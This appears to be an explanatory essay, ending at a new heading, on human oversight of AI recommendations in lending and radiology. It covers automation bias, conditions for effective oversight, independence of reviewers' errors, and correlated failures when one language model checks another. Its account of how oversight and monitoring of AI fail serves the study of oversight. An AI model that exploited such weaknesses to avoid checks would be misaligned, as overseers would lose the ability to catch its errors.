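# Human judgement independent of AI recommendations and its role in oversight

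## Why people are asked to check AI recommendations

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors what an AI system does and can step in to change it. Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use software that recommends decisions about people, and often an employee must review the recommendation before it takes effect. The employee may catch the software's errors and can consider cases that fit no rule its programmers foresaw. People who lose a benefit also want a human being to answer for the decision. Sometimes the law requires oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

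### One refused loan

In consumer lending, for example, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 people in and around the German industry and reconstructed the path of an application for a loan of up to about a million euros. The customer fills in a form, online or at a branch. The bank's software rates the customer on what the bank already knows, such as income, spending and account history. A credit agency, usually the German company Schufa, adds a credit score, which estimates how risky a borrower is. The software combines all this according to rules that the bank's managers have set, and shows an employee a green, yellow or red light. Green means that staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should reject it. Yellow means that the rules gave no clear answer, so a risk analyst looks at further evidence and decides.

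One adviser told the interviewers about a man who had taken a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay easily covered the gap. The rating system had no way to record this arrangement, so its data fields showed no income and it gave a negative answer.

That negative answer is a recommendation: an AI system's proposed answer, decision or action, put before a person who may accept or reject it. (Strictly, these German systems run on fixed if-then rules and use no machine learning, although Züger and colleagues noticed that staff called them AI anyway. The employee faces a proposed answer in both cases. With machine learning the reasons behind it are usually harder to trace.)

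A reviewer is the person who checks a recommendation and can change the outcome, and an override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the same research from the Berlin institute that led it, describes front-desk staff who see the scores but, when the signal is clear, have no authority to decide except in exceptional cases that call for an individual solution. A clerk who tells a customer about an ordinary red light is therefore passing on the result, not reviewing it. The man with the severance pay was an exceptional case, and the adviser said that a person could overrule the result.

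A reviewer can override the system by approving someone it would refuse or by refusing someone it would approve. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, calls the second kind a high-side override. In another example from the German interviews, an adviser thought a business customer was perfectly sound, but a colleague in the credit department turned the customer down because the bank had once suffered a default in the same industry.

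So overriding a recommendation doesn't prove good judgement, and US bank supervisors have long been wary of assuming that it does. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an examiners' manual with text going back to 2007, says that scores at best approximate risk but that well-designed models are usually more reliable than subjective methods. It also says examiners should expect banks to track how overridden decisions turn out. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policy, and that inconsistent ones may amount to unlawful discrimination.

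People often call the bank employee in this story a "human in the loop". Computer scientists first used the phrase for people who help train a model. The European Commission uses it for human intervention in every decision cycle of a system in use. The employee fits this second meaning because they must approve or reject each application.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

The job of checking AI recommendations varies a good deal with when the person does it. A reviewer who approves each case sees every recommendation before it takes effect. A person who monitors a running system lets it act and steps in only when something looks wrong, as the safety driver of a self-driving car does. An auditor examines decisions after they have taken effect, often in bulk. In German lending, the auditors include the banks' own audit departments, outside firms, the financial supervisor BaFin and the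 European Central Bank.

People in different oversight positions can catch different errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can correct the report on one patient before it does any harm. A clinical safety officer who watches error rates over weeks can notice that the model is getting worse, which no single scan would reveal. The same holds for loans. Any one refusal of a woman may look reasonable, and only a comparison across thousands of files will show whether the bank refuses women more often than similar men, though this comes too late for women who needed the money when they applied.

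In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices privacy in the EU's own institutions, argues that real-time oversight has the greatest consequences because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. But Züger and colleagues note that the Commission has described human intervention in every decision cycle as neither possible nor desirable. In a later checklist (2026), the EDPS asks for heavier oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter forms elsewhere. Where an organisation does rely on case-by-case approval, the reviewer's judgement is the last check before a wrong recommendation reaches the customer.

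### Automation bias

The best-known threat to that judgement is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it. A loan officer who has the severance agreement in the file and still confirms the refusal makes this error. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the bank also runs a fraud detector, and it does not flag a forged payslip. An officer makes an error of omission if they would have spotted the forgery by reading the payslip but didn't read it because no warning appeared.

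Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system performs well, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. After a hundred checks that find nothing, another looks like a waste of time. Psychologists call the resulting habit "learned carelessness", and it affects experts as well as novices. The EDPS believes specialised subject matter makes the problem worse, because reviewers who feel unqualified to challenge a result tend to leave it alone.

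### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants and cockpits. The paper starts with a system designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when conditions become abnormal.

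Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies of operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly, with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may now perform like an inexperienced one, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own actions. Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, and handling that requires more skill than normal running.

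Knowledge fades in the same way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have these skills.

Watching an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone, according to investigations that the EDPS recounts.

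A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it makes them well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because an operator whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions has no clear basis for rejecting one. She concluded more broadly that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts.

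This applies only partly to a bank. A loan file can wait until tomorrow, unlike a reactor that can fail within seconds, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when nobody hurries them. The argument about practice applies better, because an analyst who receives only the yellow files doesn't see the ordinary cases that would make the strange ones stand out. The difficulty of checking also applies. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many participants went through every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

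### Power without judgement

Oversight may require more than putting a person in place. Sterz and colleagues take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. This may require a stop button on a factory robot, but with software that ranks university applicants, the freedom to disregard the ranking may be enough. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody reads. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a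 job too dull for a normal person to stay focused on. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to everybody's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the other three qualities and use them to do harm.

With causal power, epistemic access and self-control, a person is morally responsible for the outcome, on this account. Organisations that name a reviewer so as to have someone to blame might take note, because a reviewer who lacks any of the three is not responsible in this sense. People seem to feel the difference. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. (The finding concerns how responsible people felt, which is a separate matter from how well they checked.)

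In practice, some of these conditions can be met without the others. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, employees had a formal duty to review the notices. Many passed them on without checking them properly, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS attributes this failure to intentions, since staff could have stopped a wrong notice but management wanted throughput.

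The credit agency Schufa relied on this kind of formal power in its own defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice. A woman was refused a loan after Schufa gave the lender negative information about her, and Schufa argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. But a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023), and the court treated the score itself as the decision.

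Overwork, targets and timid managers are at least visible from outside. The problem is harder when none of them is present. A loan officer may have full authority to override the AI, the complete file, plenty of time and every wish to treat the customer fairly, but still see the red light before opening the file of the man with the severance pay. Sterz and colleagues describe how a score seen early can act as an anchor, so that people notice mainly the information that agrees with it. The officer may then find the empty income field, which seems to explain the red light, and confirm the refusal, missing the severance agreement three pages later.

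Sterz and colleagues would reasonably count this as a failure of epistemic access. But their definition requires only "sufficient" knowledge, a term they leave vague on purpose to fit many settings, and the officer had all the information within reach. The man would have received the same answer if the bank had sent the letter automatically. How must a reviewer think for the check to be real?

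## What makes a judgement independent of a machine's output

One popular answer is that the reviewer needs "cognitive sovereignty". *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a June 2026 article from the World Economic Forum, describes this as the ability to stand apart from the machine and use situational judgement built over years of experience. Its example is Diana, a senior manager at a bank in Kuala Lumpur, who questions the bank's lending model, flags suspect outputs and corrects them. Regulators hold her responsible when the model makes a mistake.

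The article treats Diana's ability to recognise a mistake, her long career and her authority almost as one thing, but a person can have one without the others. A clerk with thirty years at the counter may see at once that a refusal is wrong but, like the front-desk staff in the German banks, have no power to change it. A manager who arrived last month may have that power but miss the mistake. The article itself says that age alone confers nothing and that seniority does not protect against automation bias. It even suggests that experienced executives can be the most exposed, because their experience gives them extra reasons to feel that a polished answer looks right. Experience is therefore at best a source of the ability, and authority is a separate requirement, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Independence from the machine is a further requirement, and the article gives no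 way to tell whether Diana has met it.

Other writers use the term differently. In *The extended hollowed mind*, a paper on AI in education, Klein and Klein (2025) use it for a way of behaving in which the person sets the goals, validates the tool's outputs and overrules the tool when necessary. A table of terms in *Position* (2026) attributes to them the idea of retaining independent judgement despite an AI's recommendations, which leaves "independent" undefined. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026) uses the phrase for the capacity of a state or a person to protect neural processes from unauthorised interference, in the context of brain-computer interfaces.

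### Three senses of "independent"

A reviewer's judgement can be independent of a recommendation in at least three ways, and none of them guarantees the others.

Procedural independence means that the reviewer forms a judgement before, or without, seeing the recommendation. A loan officer has it if they read the file and write down "approve" or "refuse" before the screen shows the system's recommendation. That written answer is their unaided judgement. Procedural independence concerns only the order of events, so a bank could confirm it from computer logs without knowing whether the officer makes good decisions.

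Error independence means that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong on cases where the machine is wrong than on other cases. In symbols, with the bar standing for "given that":

P(reviewer wrong | machine wrong) ≤ P(reviewer wrong | machine right)

Independence can only be seen across many files whose right answers are known. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, proposes a way to measure something very close to independence. It divides the share of the machine's own mistakes that the checker misses by the share of mistakes planted by someone else that the checker misses. A ratio of 1 means that the checker and the machine fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail together. If a loan officer misses 15 per cent of planted errors but 60 per cent of the software's own errors, the ratio is 4.

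An officer can make mistakes on the same files as the software without ever having seen its recommendations. Perhaps the software errs mostly on unusual files, which people also find difficult. Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of an officer and a particular model together, since the same officer's judgements may be independent of one model's output and closely correlated with another's.

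Evidence responsiveness means that the reviewer's verdict would change if the facts of the case changed and the recommendation stayed the same. For example, an officer might review two copies of the file of the man who took severance pay before retirement, both with a red light but only one containing the severance agreement. If the officer approves one copy and refuses the other, they are responding to the agreement, but if they refuse both, they may be responding only to the light. Responsiveness is a matter of degree, because a reviewer can notice missing income but overlook forged payslips. It also doesn't guarantee a fair or correct answer, since a reviewer can respond to the wrong facts, such as the applicant's surname.

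A reviewer can be independent of the machine and still be useless. A reviewer who ignored every file and tossed a coin would have both procedural independence and error independence, because on yes-or-no decisions a coin is wrong half the time whether or not the machine is right.

### Six reviewers

Real arrangements are usually less absurd than the coin, and harder to classify.

| Reviewer | Procedural independence | Error independence | Evidence responsiveness | Use as a check |
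|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist who writes a reading, then sees the AI agree | Yes | Unknown until measured | Yes | Good |
| Judges first, but learned the trade from the model's outputs | Yes | No | Mostly | Catches slips, misses the model's habitual errors |
| Judges first, from a summary the same model wrote | Yes | No | Only to facts in the summary | Tests the conclusion, not the reading of the file |
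| Sees the recommendation, then checks it against the raw file | No | Unknown until measured | Yes | Good if the check is thorough |
| Overrides one case in twenty at random | No | No | No | Worse than none |
| Consults a second company's model | Only if they ask before seeing the first answer | Usually not | Only through the second model | Weak |

The radiologist wrote her reading with only the scan in front of her, so the AI can't have shaped it, and a different scan would have led to a different reading. Her reading is no less independent because the AI then agreed. Matheson's *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* gives a similar example, in which doctors who separately arrive at the same diagnosis provide stronger evidence for it than doctors who work it out together. But writing first doesn't ensure that her errors are independent of the AI's, since they may both miss a faint bleed. The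 hospital would find out only by following up patients whom both had cleared.

Someone who learned a task from a model's outputs judges less independently of it, even if they record their own answer before seeing the model's. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells, and diagnosed the patient by which colour predominated. Some had advice from a simulated AI, which was right on 50 of 60 pictures and always wrong on the ten that had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI's advice got 2.2 of these ten pictures wrong on average, against 0.7 for those who worked alone. In another experiment, with 199 people, participants then diagnosed 25 pictures without the AI, and those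 who had worked with it earlier kept making its mistakes.

The same researchers, Vicente and Matute, later tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). Participants picked up less of the AI's bias when told that it was wrong 20 per cent of the time than when told that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. Even so, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who did the whole task alone.

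These tasks were short and simple, and students with the AI's advice still got nearly eight of the ten tricky pictures right on average. The size of the effect in a profession is unknown. A trainee who spent years with one model might pick up more of its errors, or fewer if they also saw how the patients fared. But the experiments do show that hiding the recommendation can't remove the influence of earlier ones. A reviewer who had been influenced this way would still notice a misplaced decimal point, but would tend to miss the errors they had learned from the model.

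A model can also influence a judgement through a summary it writes. Suppose the loan officer decides before seeing the light, but works from a one-page summary by the same AI. If the AI didn't recognise the severance agreement as income, the summary will probably list "no current income", and the officer will refuse the man for the same reason the software did. Thinking harder about the page won't reveal the missing agreement. Ghanem describes the same problem in software. When one process writes both a program and its tests, the tests share the program's assumptions and confirm only that it does what the model expected. The officer can still catch a bad inference, such as a refusal the summary doesn't support, but will miss a mistake the AI made in reading the file.

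The officer who sees the red light and then opens the raw file has no procedural independence, but may still be the better check. If they would reject the refusal on finding the severance agreement, they are responding to the evidence. The danger is that seeing the light first affects what they look for. Ghanem holds that if a person reads the machine's verdict before forming a view, their errors are no longer independent of the machine's. That probably depends on the task. An officer who re-adds a column of expenses will usually notice if the AI's total is wrong, even if they saw that total first. But when they judge whether a business plan "looks sound", a first impression can influence the rest of their assessment.

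The reviewer who overrides one case in twenty at random fails on every count, but would look quite good in a management report. If the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no loan decisions and gets 100 wrong, the reviewer reverses 50, correcting about 5 mistakes and making about 45 right decisions wrong. The bank ends up with about 140 wrong decisions instead of 100. The reviewer is wrong on about 95 per cent of the cases where the software is wrong, and on about 5 per cent of the cases where it is right.

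In a study cited by a World Economic Forum article, radiologists overrode an AI tool in only about 2 per cent of more than 32,000 scans, and when they disagreed with it they were right nearly nine times in ten. A supervisor who judged vigilance by counting overrides would rate these radiologists below reviewers who overrode the tool more often but were right less often.

A reviewer who consults a second company's model before seeing the first model's recommendation technically meets the requirement for procedural independence, but may not have formed any view of their own. The second model may also be a poor source of a second opinion, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a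 question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies.

Later studies found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared some wrong answers on hard science questions, both with high measured confidence, although that comparison covered only 46 questions. These results show how often models that are both wrong give the same answer, not whether they go wrong on the same cases. They still matter to the reviewer, because comparing two identical wrong answers does not reveal the error.

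Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict whether two models will fail together than checking which company made them. They used a file-compression program to estimate how much hidden structure the two models' ordinary writing shared. Across 38 models, the least similar pairs showed about half as much correlated failure on other tests as the most similar pairs. They leave to future work whether picking dissimilar models would give a reviewer better second opinions, but warn that an extra reviewer with the same weaknesses adds only "nominal redundancy".

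### Thinking for oneself, with help

A good reviewer doesn't have to work alone. Philosophers debate a closely related ideal, epistemic autonomy, which roughly means thinking for oneself. Matheson describes two characters who get it wrong. The Maverick takes nobody's word for anything, and so knows very little and holds mistaken beliefs that friends could have corrected. The Codependent hands nearly every question to someone else, including the question of whom to ask. Matheson places the virtue between them and defines it as a disposition to judge well when and how to rely on one's own thinking and when to rely on other people's, to inquire accordingly, and to do this out of love of the truth.

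Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* (2022) adds that the opposite of thinking for yourself is mere deference, or believing something solely because somebody said it. Other people may supply the reasons, and even teach you how to weigh them, as long as you do the weighing. Matheson quotes another philosopher, King, who says autonomy requires thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves". By this standard, the loan officer can phone the man's former employer or ask a colleague how severance pay works and still make an independent judgement.

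In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) accepts most of this but objects to the name. Levy imagines a planet where philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down" and explain, when pressed, that it often requires respectful listening. Levy thinks "autonomy" is almost as bad a name for a virtue that consists largely in relying on others well, and that it makes it harder to answer people on social media who tell everyone to "do your own research". Levy prefers Heather Battaly's term "intellectual interdependence". People with this virtue think with others and defer actively, asking whether the source is competent, whether the experts agree and whether the claim is plausible.

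Much of this dispute is about words, but Levy concedes that people who see themselves as thinking with others may defer too easily, and may keep quiet about something only they know because it doesn't fit the group's conclusion. Levy answers that institutions such as anonymous peer review can protect dissent and make it useful. The risk is directly relevant to reviewers, because organisations employ them partly to raise inconvenient facts.

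Levy also thinks that pure deference is very rare, in reply to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who had described a "non-discriminating reflector", someone who passes on a source's claims without filtering them for plausibility. The Australian staff who passed on Robodebt notices without properly checking them may have come close. But a plausibility filter is too weak for oversight. Refusing a loan to a man whose income field is empty is plausible, so an officer could test every recommendation for plausibility and still confirm that one, because the reason to reject the recommendation is in the file.

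Matheson's standard falls short of what oversight needs for a different reason. An officer who works from the AI's summary meets it, because the officer weighs the reasons personally and Matheson allows others to supply them. That is harmless in most of life, but here the reasons come from the system under review, which has already selected the facts in the summary. Klein and Klein's "calibrated sovereignty" comes closer. They accept that people can rely on tools and be persuaded by an AI's well-reasoned argument without losing sovereignty, but the user must be able to trace and revise the reasons behind an output. An officer who traced "no current income" back to the file would find the agreement.

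### Organisational independence

Engineers and auditors often use "independence" to describe who employs and pays the checker. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem argues that such rules have served as a proxy for error independence, and that they stop working as one when the checker and the developer use the same AI. Two firms with separate owners, managers and budgets can license the same model, and will then share its blind spots.

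Separation never guaranteed separate errors among people, either. In a well-known experiment from 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to one another, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than independent errors would have done. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs by AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. On 429 of the million test cases at least two programs failed together, where independence predicted about 115. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the instructions that were hard or ambiguous. (Separate programs still helped. When three of them voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.)

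An analyst who has the same employer as the people who run the scoring software may still make quite different mistakes from the software's if the analyst learned the job on farm loans.

Separate employment protects a reviewer's freedom to report a disagreement, and Ghanem thinks the old organisational rules are still valuable for human reviewers. Some of the advisers in the Polish employment offices, whose managers forbade overrides, may have been held back more by those managers than by poor judgement.

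## Independent agreement and compliance

Two hypothetical loan officers at the same bank, Marta and Jonas, each review 1,000 AI recommendations in a year and accept 980. Marta reads every file and accepts a recommendation when the file supports it. Jonas accepts whatever the screen shows, except in 20 cases, which he overrides more or less at random because his manager dislikes a record with no overrides. The bank's log shows a 98 per cent acceptance rate for both.

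Nobody could use the log to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, because it records what they decided but not how. An acceptance rate of 98 per cent is not suspicious in itself. If the software is wrong on 25 of the 1,000 files, a perfect reviewer would accept 97.5 per cent. As the software gets more accurate, a careful reviewer's record looks more like a careless one's.

### Telling Marta from Jonas

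The bank can see the difference by separating the software's right recommendations from its wrong ones. Suppose 18 of Marta's 20 overrides were of wrong recommendations, while Jonas overrode recommendations regardless of whether they were right.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 973 of 975 | 7 of 25 | 9 |
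| Jonas | About 955 of 975 | 24 or 25 of 25 | About 44 |

Marta accepts nearly all the good advice and just over a quarter of the bad. Jonas accepts 98 per cent of each.

Finding the 25 mistakes is the hard part. The bank learns that it should have refused a loan if the customer defaults, but when it wrongly refuses someone, that customer goes elsewhere and the bank never learns that they would have repaid. One way around this is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real recommendations.

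The test of evidence responsiveness, which puts two versions of the severance file under the same red light, would also distinguish Marta from Jonas, because only Marta would change her verdict on finding the agreement. If the bank instead keeps the facts the same and switches the light from red to green, Jonas will change his verdict. In practice Marta would remember a man she had refused last week, so the bank would have to give the two versions to different officers, and would then learn more about its officers as a group than about any one of them.

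Review times are easier evidence to get, because the bank already has them. Marta might spend two minutes on a teacher with a steady salary and forty on a man who owns three companies, while Jonas spends fifteen seconds on each. Times that don't rise with difficulty suggest that an officer isn't reading the files. Review times aren't proof either way, since an expert may recognise a strange case at a glance, and an officer who knows that the bank is timing them can leave a file open without reading it.

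### Compliance, deference and reliance

Jonas's habit is compliance, which means he accepts a recommendation because the software made it, whatever the evidence in the case shows. A third officer, Elif, also accepts many recommendations without reading the file, but only for ordinary salaried customers, because the bank's own figures show that the software makes fewer mistakes on them than the officers do. She spends her time on the other files. This is deference, a reasoned policy of following a source she judges more reliable than herself.

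Changing the facts in a salaried customer's file would change neither Elif's verdict nor Jonas's. To tell the two apart, the bank would have to change what they know about the software. If it told both that last week's update had doubled the error rate, Elif would go back to reading files and Jonas would carry on as before.

Reliance, the broader term, means letting a recommendation influence a decision for any reason. It is justified when the reviewer has good grounds, either from checking the case or from knowing how well the system does on similar cases. Deference can be unjustified, as it would be if Elif trusted the software on the man with the severance pay because of her figures for salaried customers, which didn't cover cases like his. Compliance often gives the right answer because the software is usually right.

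Philosophers have argued that deferring to a better judge can be rational. But even when Elif, who signs off on files at a bank, is right to defer to its software, her signature on those files is not an independent check. If the bank treats it as a second opinion, it counts the software's judgement twice.

### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, psychologists have a standard measure of how far advice moves a person. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

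weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Marta thinks a customer can safely borrow €200,000. The software recommends €300,000, and she settles on €225,000. Her weight of advice is (225,000 − 200,000) ÷ (300,000 − 200,000), or 0.25, which means she moved a quarter of the way to the software's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

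The measure is undefined when the reviewer and the machine agree independently, which in a good year would be most cases. If Marta's first estimate is already €300,000, for example, the formula divides by zero.

The weight also doesn't show why someone changed their estimate. If the software's figure prompts Marta to look again and she finds a guarantor she had missed, she may move all the way to €300,000. Her weight is then 1, the same as if she had copied the number, even though she was responding to the evidence. A low weight isn't always better, either. If Marta and the software were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, splitting the difference (a weight of 0.5) would give the best estimate on average, so 0.25 would be too low.

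Averages also hide differences between people. If half the staff in an office ignore the software and the other half copy it, the average is 0.5, which looks like sensible compromise even though nobody compromised. A person can also score above 1 by moving past the advice, or below 0 by moving away from it. For approve-or-refuse decisions, the measure can only be 0 or 1, and it is defined only for people who initially disagreed with the advice.

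Finally, asking for a first estimate changes what the researcher is trying to measure. Jonas never makes one in his normal work. Writing one down requires him to look at the file, and he may then defend his estimate.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this last problem by varying the advice on the same question instead of asking for a first answer. They studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, the strategic use of a tool for a particular task, such as a calculator for a sum. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers their work, describes surrender as the point where the output replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting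 it.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though the tempting answer is ten.) Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random. It gave a short explanation and sounded equally confident in both cases.

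People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those who had access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's effect. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and people working alone were wrong about 54 per cent of the time. Many of those who "followed" the bad advice would probably have made a mistake without it. If the people who consulted the chatbot were as able as everyone else, its advice turned roughly 26 in every 100 answers from right to wrong. The true number may be lower, since people who enjoy hard thinking consulted it less. Even so, 26 in 100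 is a large effect for advice that people were free to ignore.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence didn't fall measurably as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the AI's answers.

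In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those without a time limit answered 80 per cent of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. With the time limit, the figures were 71 and 12 per cent. The limit lowered accuracy in both cases, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that it made people less selective about which advice to follow. In the third experiment, they paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right. People did better, but their accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right.

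It is less clear how many of these people had stopped thinking. The experiments recorded answers, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same as someone who copied the last line. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since following a statistically better system may be the best thing to do. Their term would therefore cover Elif as well as Jonas. But most participants had less evidence than Elif, because nobody had shown them figures on how often the chatbot was right.

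### Fewer rejections in the radiology department

A change in how often people accept advice is much harder to interpret in most real work than in puzzles, where the correct answers are known.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on scans at a large academic health system. Their records cover 117,063 scans signed by 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024. The tool arrived at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and 62,915 of the scans, signed by 187 radiologists, date from the period with AI. When the tool detects a clot, it shows an orange alert and a preview of the image with the suspicious region highlighted.

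In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the tool flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 per cent, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed in 2 to 3 per cent of cases throughout.

The radiologists' rejections fell from 30 to 12 per 100 flagged scans, which could mean that they learned when to trust the tool or that they began accepting its mistakes. If 12 of the flags were false alarms each year, the radiologists dismissed at least 18 real clots in the first year and may have judged every scan correctly by the second. If 30 were false alarms, they may have been exactly right in the first year, but by the second they were accepting at least 18 clots that weren't there, and patients were taking blood thinners for no reason. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing which flags were false and checking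 whether the radiologists still rejected them.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer both explanations, learning and automation bias, and add a third, that hospitals may encourage agreement with the tool to avoid missed diagnoses and legal liability. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an orange alert leaves a record of having done so, while one who accepts a false alarm can cite the software's alert as the reason.

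Later scans of the same patients help only a little in judging whether the radiologist or the tool was right. Of 35,896 patients scanned with the tool in use, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had first diagnosed a clot against the tool's advice, the radiologist and the tool agreed on 54 per cent of the later scans that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Patients who need a second scan within a month are also unlikely to be typical.

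The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse over the highlighted image before signing. Those who did so for about 26 per cent of alerts agreed with the tool's positive findings 91 per cent of the time. Those who rarely did so (8 per cent of alerts) and those who often did (45 per cent) both agreed 81 per cent of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the tool, while those who often hovered were actively vetting it. Radiologists with the same agreement rate may therefore work in quite different ways. Hovering is a crude measure, however, since a radiologist can study the scan itself without hovering over the highlighted image. The alerts also nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the case, so a diligent radiologist could already have begun an independent reading.

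Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the tool's positive findings. The 5 per cent who disagreed most in a given year rejected about 65 per cent or more at the start, 30 per cent by the second year and about half by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20 per cent to none. Accepting every finding need not mean that a radiologist had stopped exercising judgement, because there were few to assess. The median radiologist in the AI period read only about five of these scans a month, and the tool flagged about one in ten, which amounts to six or seven flags a year. Years of experience showed no clear relationship with agreement.

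### When the employer wants agreement

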